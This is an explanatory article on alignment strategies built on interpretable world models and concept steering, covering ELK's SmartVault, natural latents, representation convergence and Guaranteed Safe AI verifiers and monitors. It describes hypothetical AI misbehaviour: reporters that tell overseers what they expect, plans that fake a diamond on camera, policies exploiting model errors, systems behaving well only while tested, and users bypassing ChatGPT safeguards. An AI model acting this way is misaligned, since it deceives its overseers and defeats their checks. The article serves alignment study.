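# Interpretable world models and concept steering as alignment strategies

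## World models, learned concepts and the two strategies

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult partly because nobody writes down what a modern AI should know or want. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well, and people cannot read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Some alignment proposals therefore aim to make the AI's knowledge of the world something people can read and check. People could then state goals in terms of the things that knowledge describes, or even prove that a plan is safe. In other, less ambitious proposals, researchers would look inside a trained AI for one important concept, such as "human flourishing", and make it the AI's goal or change its strength.

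### An agent that plans

A robot vacuum cleaner has to clean a living room and return to its charger before the battery runs out. At each step it receives an observation, here a camera image, and performs an action, a command to its motors. It chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the current task and the history of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) in effect defines a policy as π(action | history, task), where the bar means "given".

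A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. The simplest kind has the form p(next observation | history, action). For example, it might predict what a robot's camera will show if the robot turns left. The expression doesn't include the task, because a sofa is in the same place whether the robot is cleaning or going home. Many world models predict a compressed description of the room instead of the image itself, since the robot needs the sofa's position but not the colour of every pixel.

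The robot still needs a way to prefer one future to another. Its designers supply a reward, a number for each step that measures progress on the task. From experience the robot then learns a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity it estimates is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number a little below 1. A spot far from the charger with 2% of the battery left has a low value, even if the robot has just picked up a lot of dust. In more elaborate agents the value function may score a plan or a thought instead of a place on the floor.

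With these parts the robot can plan. It generates many candidate sequences of motor commands, runs each one through the world model, and scores the predicted results. It then carries out only the first command of the best sequence, looks at the room again and starts over. Zhu explains that replanning after each new observation lets the agent correct for errors in its predictions. Because replanning at every step takes a lot of computation, designers can instead train the policy inside the world model, where it improves by trial and error on predicted futures. The trained policy then acts in the real room without any search.

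In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, an agent that learns in this way to play the video game Minecraft. They first trained a world model on recorded play. Next they added small output networks for the policy and the reward, and later one for the value function. In the last phase they froze the world model and trained only the policy and the value function, using futures that the model generated. They set γ to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. Inside the network, the parts that handle the task receive information from the world model but send none back, so the current goal can affect the model's predictions only through the agent's actions.

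Zhu observes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions along with their results. Alignment proposals generally need a narrower sense, in which a world model is the part of a system that represents the current state of the world and predicts what will happen, as distinct from the system's goals and actions.

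A "model-free" agent learns its policy directly from experience, without a built-in world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) nevertheless proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned one. The theorem applies to agents that perform close to optimally on a large and varied set of simple goals in an environment they can fully observe. Researchers can compute an approximate model of the environment from the actions such an agent chooses when given many goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), shows that the bound on this model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. It also extends the result to less general agents. The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not whether the network stores it in a part that people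 could inspect and understand.

### Activations and learned concepts

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists, called the network's *activations*, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. When researchers say they have found something "inside" a network, they usually mean a pattern in the activations at some layer.

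*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) also uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain what such a finding means. A network receives camera images and outputs motor commands. If a simple formula, applied to the activations at a middle layer, gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room, then the activations contain a world model, in the modest sense that they represent the current state of the room. Li and colleagues do not require the network to be able to simulate the future. The formula must be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the position from the raw camera image, without the network. Researchers therefore tend to allow only a weighted sum of the activations, or something slightly more complex. The small model they train for this purpose is called a *probe*.

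Li and colleagues add the condition that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple formula recovers the same thing from the input. For example, tables of which words tend to occur near each other already contain a rough map of geography and of social relations. If a network takes such tables as its input, a researcher who finds the map in its activations has learned little about the network.

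A *learned concept* is the same idea on a smaller scale. It is an internal representation, formed in training, of something people can name. In a well-known case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built sentiment predictors of the time.

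On this view a system can perform perfectly and still have no world model. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table. This is compatible with the theorem about general agents, which shows that an outsider could reconstruct a model from behaviour alone, whereas Li and colleagues ask how the network is organised inside. A strategy that depends on people reading the world model needs that model to exist inside the network.

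A network may encode a concept without using it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and separate four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later stages can use, and later stages actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but a simple decoder can extract it only after much further processing. A rat's brain might record the texture of a maze wall in an accessible form and never use it in the search for food. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that later work has questioned how much the network relies on the sentiment neuron for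 its predictions, with unclear results.

Some definitions require that a network use its representation of a concept. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), part of a network represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires that the activations be capable of getting the property wrong. For example, a pattern that represents diamonds should be able to activate by mistake on a convincing fake; otherwise there is little reason to say that it represents diamonds rather than anything that glitters. Information in an accessible format is enough for reading a network, but changing what the network does requires a pattern that it uses.

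### The diamond and the camera

A good world model does not by itself give an agent the right goal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. A diamond sits on a pedestal in a building full of sensors and actuators. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. A learned predictor takes the camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each one looks. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions that score best. This is the same planning loop as the vacuum cleaner's, except that human approval replaces the value function.

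Some sequences of actions end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a picture of a diamond while the real one leaves the building. They score just as well as sequences that protect the diamond, because the owners measured the camera image and not whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with adding more cameras. Extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and it seems dangerous if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

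This difficulty is an instance of the *pointers problem* of how to aim an AI at something in the world when its designers can measure only observations. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces it to the fact that people's values mostly concern *latent variables*, quantities that people do not observe directly but infer to explain what they observe, such as a stranger's happiness or the diamond behind the image. People also care about the true value of such a variable, not only their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the pictures. They give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, and the AI concludes that killings should be kept out of the news.

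Better measurement would not remove the whole problem, because latent variables are part of somebody's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. For example, a person may sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will predict the world badly, while an AI with a better model will have no variable for the ghosts' happiness. By contrast, Wentworth argues that even an alien with a radically different model could recognise the pattern that people call a tree, since one tree yields information about others. Research on natural latents, concepts that the structure of the world would lead different learners to share, tries to establish how much of what people care about corresponds to such concepts.

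The SmartVault's predictor can forecast a doctored video correctly only if its internal computation reflects the doctoring in some way. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report missing facts that its internal computation already reflects. An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest on the hard ones.

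Christiano and colleagues construct a case in which this fails. The predictor represents the world as a list of positions and what each one contains, while people use coarser categories, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, finds the diamond in the predictor's list and converts its position into the human category. Another, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Both fit the training data equally well, because trainers chose cases that people judge correctly. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. When the video is a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still in the vault.

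Attempts to favour the direct translator have met with further counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera, but a reporter could earn that reward by randomising its answers. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes detecting when the usual explanation for a model's prediction no longer applies. Normally, the model predicts a steady image of a diamond because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the image stays the same but that explanation no longer holds. Researchers who could detect this change would know that something was wrong without first translating the model's concepts into human ones. This requires a precise notion of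 what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and the organisation did not have an adequate one when it published the proposal.

### Three uses for a readable model

ELK is about getting answers to particular questions, while Thane Ruthenis's essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) considers what people could do with the entire world model. The essay supposes that interpretability tools, methods for finding out what a network's internals mean, let people read and edit everything an AI knows about the world, while its plans, thoughts and values remain opaque. Ruthenis argues that this would be enough for robust alignment, mainly because it would solve the pointers problem. Designers could define success by the model's own variable for the diamond instead of by pixels.

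Ruthenis focuses on the world model rather than, say, the AI's goals because he thinks people could decode the whole model at once if they worked out the format of its concepts. Many parts of an AI have to draw on its knowledge, including the planner and every learned habit that responds to some feature of the situation, and they can all use the same concepts only if the format is consistent. He sees no similar reason for the inner workings of habits and goals to share a format, so people might have to decipher those one at a time.

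He suggests that designers could use such a model to re-aim the existing AI, by training it further with a measure of success that refers to the right variable rather than a shallow correlate of it. The model might also make it easier to redirect an AI's internal planning process, since people would have to locate only the target and not the process.

Alternatively, they could discard everything except the interpreted world model and train a new policy on it. The new policy would not start out with any unwanted goals the original AI may have acquired during training. Hafner and colleagues did something similar with Dreamer 4, training a policy inside a frozen world model. But they did not need to interpret that model, and their agent learned what to pursue from rewards in the recorded data. Ruthenis would instead take the target from a concept that people had found in the model.

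The remaining option is to write a search procedure over the model by hand. Ruthenis expects this procedure to be fairly simple, because most of an agent's competence comes from the knowledge it searches through. Hand-written code would also give designers more room for safeguards. However, a model stops learning once designers remove it from its AI, so they would also have to program a way to improve it.

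The possible targets he lists are human values, an indirect pointer to them such as the process of moral philosophy, corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction), and "do what I mean", the faithful translation of an order into the AI's own terms. If none of these works, people could give the model no goal and study it as an oracle, hoping for insights that help with the rest of the problem.

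### Building afresh or re-aiming

Some proposals in this area train a new policy on the extracted world model, or write a search over it, so none of the original agent's goals and habits remain. Others re-aim the existing AI, which leaves most of them in place.

One strategy is to keep a world model that people have checked and build a new agent to use it. The model may be extracted from a trained network, as in Ruthenis's essay, or people may write it themselves; Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, has pursued models precise enough to support proofs about the results of actions. A commenter on the essay describes an intermediate plan in which AI modules would help people construct a world model they understand. Developers would then discard the modules and train a new policy that knows the world only through that model. The commenter considers re-aiming an existing AI "much more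 hopeless".

This strategy needs a world model that people can separate from the rest of the system. Ruthenis concedes that the AI systems of early 2023 did not seem to keep their knowledge in one unified model, though he sees strong theoretical reasons to expect that of more capable systems. For example, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It kept to the change when the subject was the tower, but it did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome, as it would be expected to if it kept all its facts about Rome together. People must also understand what the parts of the model represent well enough to find the target among them. The model must be accurate in situations that the original agent never visited, because a new policy will try things that the old one did not. Zhu notes that the success of simulated training in general depends on the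 model's accuracy, particularly outside the training data. If a policy earns a high score by exploiting an error in the model, people have to notice the error before they rely on the policy. The resulting agent must also be capable enough that developers would choose it over the one they discarded.

The fallback strategy keeps the trained agent and changes which of its concepts it pursues. Designers might edit the value function to score the chosen concept highly, or replace the goal of an internal search. They might also add a steering vector, a direction that strengthens or weakens the concept, to the network's activations while it runs. With these methods, people need to understand far less of the model, only the chosen concept and its surroundings, but they give up the prospect of a proof.

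The fallback, however, relies on the agent having learned the right concept. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay is very optimistic about finding usable pointers to objects such as chairs, but very pessimistic about finding them for human values. A third holds that the concepts available in a finished AI depend on how its training went, so people must influence the training as well as search the AI for good goals afterwards. Even where the right concept exists, researchers have to distinguish it from similar ones. "What people would call flourishing" may look much like "flourishing" in every case they test, just as the human simulator looks like the direct translator. The agent must also use the pattern that represents the concept when it decides what to do, because changing a pattern that only carries information would not change its choices. Finally, the new goal must replace the agent's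 earlier ones.

The concept has to keep its meaning as the agent learns. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world, and new evidence can lead the agent to revise it. After such an *ontology shift*, the old concept may no longer correspond to one clear thing, and an agent whose goal refers to that concept would be pursuing something that its model of the world no longer contains.

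## Whether an AI's concepts match human ones

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct predictions, not for using human categories, and two models can make the same predictions while using quite different quantities internally. The SmartVault's predictor, for instance, kept a list of positions and their contents, whereas its owners wanted to know whether the diamond was in the vault. If the categories of capable AIs usually differed this much from human ones, people who inspected a world model would find little they could name.

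According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, an AI's concepts will usually match human ones. The hypothesis is that a few quantities carry nearly all the information about the physical world that is useful at a distance, so a wide range of learners will arrive at the same high-level summaries of it. These would include many everyday human concepts.

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, illustrates the idea with a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. The observer soon loses all information about individual molecules and can predict the gas only from quantities that collisions don't change, namely its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This would be true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas rather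 than the design of the observer's mind.

Both alignment strategies rely on some version of the hypothesis. People who write a world model can choose its categories, but the model will predict well only if those categories summarise the world well. People who extract a model from a trained network also need the network's categories to translate into their own. Re-aiming or steering a trained agent requires only one concept to match, but it has to be the concept that matters, and "human flourishing" is harder to match than temperature.

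Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from everything a word might refer to, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. This is some evidence that human minds pick out similar concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that other kinds of minds do too. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee it.

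### Mediation and redundancy

Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of the gas. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*: to an observer who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

so Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that an observer can work out Λ from either part alone. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

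Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of the gas comes close to meeting both. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once you know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region don't help predict those in the other.

Real quantities rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. Approximate mediation requires I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, which means that learning X₁ removes at most ε bits of uncertainty about X₂ if the observer already knows Λ. Approximate redundancy requires H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, which means that an observer who has seen either part alone has, on average, at most ε bits of uncertainty left about Λ.

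For example, suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and its probability of heads, θ, could be anything between 0 and 1. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If we don't know θ, seeing 400 heads in X₁ suggests there will be about 400 in X₂. Once we know θ, we learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so θ satisfies mediation exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately. The proportion of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/500), which is at most 0.022, so each half of the flips typically gives an estimate within about 0.02 of θ. Neither half is enough to determine the later decimal places, so the halves share only a rounded version of θ.

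An exact copy of the first half also mediates, trivially, because someone who has the copy learns nothing from seeing the first half again. But the copy is not redundant, because nobody could recover it from the second half. If the coin is fair, all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences remain equally likely. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because an observer can work it out from either half, but it does not mediate, because knowing it leaves the halves as related as before.

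How an observer divides up the world also matters. A single flip reveals very little about the coin's bias θ, so the bias is approximately redundant across flips only when the observer groups them into large batches.

### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. Alice uses a latent Λᴬ and Bob uses Λᴮ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could in principle compute Λᴬ. For alignment, Alice can stand for people and Bob for an AI.

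The theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to pick out X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them, and that each agent's latent mediates between the two. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent then determines Alice's. Redundancy gives Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob's latent mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). These are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

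The proof in the other direction depends on the copied coin flips. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself. Alice's guarantee must hold for this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂. These two results give the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption.

Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, an observer who knows the mediating latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where the redundant variable is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly because of coins that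 are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

The theorem proves that a translation exists, but people would still have to find it. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent, and an exact one requires the two parts to be independent given some quantity that can be computed from either part alone. The theorem also assumes that both parties make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which is demanding when one party is an AI that knows more than people do. An AI with better physics might still agree with its owners about where a diamond will be tomorrow, but the guarantee doesn't apply where the AI predicts better than they do.

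Even with the guarantee, Bob's model need not contain Alice's latent as a separate variable that she could find and edit. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to represent natural latents. Every mediator contains at least the information in the natural latent, so their unproven intuition is that a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel would tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest.

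### How far the theory has come

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) that the mathematics available at the time fell well short of establishing the hypothesis. Wentworth thought the biggest problem with his earlier results was that they handled approximation poorly, and natural latents largely solved that problem.

Applications have gone less well. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of an existing image-generating network. They hoped that editing natural latents inside the network would let users make changes such as moving one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the attempt. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

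Some interpretability researchers chose image generators because they want to learn about physical people and dogs, and they consider the statistics of the words "person" and "dog" a less direct way to do so. Others prefer language models because words already correspond closely to human concepts. Anyone whose alignment strategy relies on a language model's concept of a diamond has to show that the concept represents diamonds themselves and not only how people write about them.

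In his 2025 update, Wentworth writes that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and that he and Lorell are looking for the next one. The theory identifies which information has to pass between parts of a system, but not the form in which a mind or network would store it. It also does not supply the laws that relate high-level variables, such as the gas laws. Wentworth considers it even more open how a trained network represents structure in its environment, which a researcher needs to know to find a particular concept in the network.

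Several commenters on the update think the theory is much further from its goal than this suggests. One compares seeking a formula for good concepts to seeking one for a strong economy, since many separate ideas go into both. Another objects that natural latents do not distinguish particular objects, such as one rigid body, from categories, such as "tree", although this distinction is elementary in the study of language.

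Wentworth is interested in why scientists describe so many systems with similar diagrams of parts and connections. In a further objection, one commenter attributes this to people being able to keep track of only a few interacting causes at once. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C would need a vast number of arrows, so people run a simulation instead. If so, some of the summaries that seem natural to people reflect the limits of human minds, and an AI without those limits might not need them.

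### What different networks have in common

Researchers can also measure how similar the representations in existing networks are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Activations from two networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For each captioned image in a set from Wikipedia, they found the images with the closest activations in a vision model and the captions closest to its own in a language model. They scored each pair of models by the proportion of these neighbours that matched, averaged over all the images. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, even when paired with vision models trained only on images.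 In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the models that did well on the most tasks also agreed most with each other.

The agreement between images and text is modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, using ten neighbours and the original 1,024 image–caption pairs, where chance would give about 0.01. Enlarging the collection to 15 million pairs lowered the score to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may have the same nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

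The score for images and text stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. More informative captions helped, but with little gain beyond 100 to 250 words. The trend towards higher agreement in more capable models has also weakened. Recent language models that outperform the original ones on reasoning tests do not agree with vision models as much as the earlier trend predicted.

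Part of the original evidence was a statistical artefact. On some measures, wide networks look similar even when their activations are random. Deep networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deep networks have more pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which image, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. In their study of 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between language-model capability and one widely used measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger et al. infer that networks are converging on which inputs are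 close together, but not on how far apart they are.

Other researchers dispute how far the convergence extends. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the inputs with links of the shortest possible total length, and found that models increasingly agree on these links too. Agreement dropped when the distances also had to match. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value under a rule that cuts a shared neighbour's weight by about 60% if two models' distances differ by 10%. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the links mostly repeat the evidence from the neighbour score. They also show that correcting the score for the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, and conclude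 that convergence at the global scale remains an open question.

The results are most encouraging for alignment when they concern broad categories or networks that learn from the same kind of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but its survey of the hypothesis finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

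Most of these comparisons are between networks, so they provide less evidence about people. Huh and colleagues do cite studies in which networks and people judge the similarity of images in much the same way. But networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so they would pick up some human categories even if the physical world favoured none. The measurements also come mainly from models of images, video, sound and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions, the kind a planning agent needs.

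### Near-copies of a concept

Researchers also have to distinguish the right concept from very similar ones. For example, an AI's concept of whether a diamond is safe may be hard to tell apart from its concept of whether the owners believe it is safe.

Natural latents provide a partial answer. Two exact natural latents over the same pair of observables must be functions of each other, so they carry the same information. The diamond's location and its owners' beliefs can both be natural latents only over different observables. The location would explain why a camera and a hand on the pedestal give matching evidence, while the beliefs would explain why the owners' remarks match their decisions about insurance. Researchers could in principle tell the two concepts apart by specifying the observables, if they knew which to choose.

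The approximate version offers much less protection. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts agree in 999 out of 1,000 of the situations a model predicts. Knowing whether one applies then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the other does, far less than the error in the coin example. This error is an average, so rare situations add little to it. But the one situation where the concepts disagree could be the one with a fake diamond on the pedestal, and an agent searching for plans that score well on the wrong concept has a reason to bring that situation about.

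The measurements of existing networks do not rule out this kind of mismatch. Koepke and colleagues found agreement on broad categories but disagreement about details, which is where near-copies differ.

### Whether human values are natural concepts

One commenter on Wentworth's update accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on the kind of mind an agent has. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for people and much less so for an AI. The argument from the gas does not apply to these concepts, because what is funny depends on the observer and the energy of a gas does not.

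A possible reply is that people are part of the world that an AI has to predict. If someone laughs at a joke on Monday and at a similar one on Friday, their sense of humour explains the connection, and an observer could estimate that sense of humour from either occasion. It could therefore be an approximate natural latent over that person's behaviour, and an AI could represent it without finding anything funny. Another commenter in the same discussion distinguishes between a system that contains human value concepts and one in which people can point at them. A human-like mind would make it more likely that the concepts are present, but not that people can point at them, which the commenter thinks is necessary for good outcomes.

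The first commenter raises another objection that is harder to answer. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and how they change probably depends on how human minds work. An AI with a different kind of mind could start from the same concepts and extend them differently. The commenter therefore thinks designers would have to aim the AI at an indirect specification such as *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter doubts that an AI would learn this concept unless people taught it, and finds it hard to see how they would point the AI at the concept even then.

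One reason for the doubt is that an observer must, by definition, be able to recover a natural latent from each of two observable parts of the world, and nobody has yet observed people at the end of such a process of reflection. There may also be no compact quantity to recover. Another commenter argues that a person's values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships with other people and institutions, and that they will probably be just as scattered in an advanced AI. The objection is weaker for narrower targets, such as keeping a diamond in a vault, because the diamond's location affects many things that both people and an AI can observe.

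## Writing an exact simulator and proving actions safe in it

People can avoid depending on a trained network's concepts by writing the world model themselves. An *exact simulator* is a world model written in explicit mathematics or code, precise enough to support proofs about the results of actions. People could then let a powerful AI propose actions without having to trust it, and carry out only those proven safe in the model.

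*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs that work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of bridges.

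### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a post by David Dalrymple (davidad), describes an earlier version of the design. The proposal separates jobs that end-to-end training would merge into one network. Some parts learn how the world works and what people want, others make plans, and others act.

AI services called modellers would draft a formal world model from scientific data, and people would review the drafts much as programmers review code. Other services, called elicitors, would help people state what they want in the language of the model. Some elicitors would look for futures that meet the stated requirements but people would hate. A planner would then search for policies that do well on the requirements, while a verified simulator looked for ways each policy could go wrong. Another program would choose a policy as a compromise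 between the stakeholders, who would decide whether to deploy it. The deployed policy would hand detailed tasks to smaller policies that run only briefly.

The plan depends on several hypotheses. The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that researchers can train a world model that a group of people fully understands and that is accurate enough to end the period of acute risk from AI. The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can identify features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. Formally checking the policy must also become practical soon enough for developers to adopt it. If one of these hypotheses is false, davidad expects people to notice before deployment, which would make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This expectation does not cover an error in the model that nobody notices.

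One commenter on the post restates the plan for the much smaller task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. People write a model covering everything from quantum chemistry to strawberries and plates. They then ask for a proof that a policy completes the task, with no other large effects, under every version of the model they consider possible. The commenter points out that a policy able to do this is probably itself a highly capable AI, so finding it is much the same task as building and aligning one.

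Dalrymple later marked the post as largely out of date. He and his colleagues credit Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) with the idea of dividing a safe AI into parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

### How an action gets approved

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components. The *world model* describes how actions affect the world, the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model.

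Let S be the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The world model is then a function

m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where Δ(O × S) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and P means that the model may return a set of these distributions instead of a single one. Because the model predicts the next state as well as the next observation, a specification can refer to things that no sensor shows. The owners of the SmartVault could write a specification about the diamond's location, and a doctored video would not satisfy it, provided that their model covered the ways of doctoring a video.

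The specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs during a cleaning run. The verifier computes or bounds this number. If the result lies in a permitted range, say at most one in a million, the robot may start.

In the strictest version, an AI proposes an action or a whole policy, together with a proof that it meets the specification in the model. The verifier checks the proof and blocks the proposal if the proof contains a mistake. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people don't need to trust or understand the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a world model will often be easier to interpret than a policy. For instance, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

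An approved system still needs supervision, because the world may not behave as the model predicts. A monitor can compare new observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. A self-driving car cannot just switch off on a motorway, so its backup must be able to stop it safely. Operators can also approve a policy for a limited period and require a new proof before renewing the approval.

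### Grading the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if people managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
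| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks that link some concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
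| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, combined with the use of internal states |
| 8 | | | Full coverage in the limit, with a known measure of what remains after a finite time |
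| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
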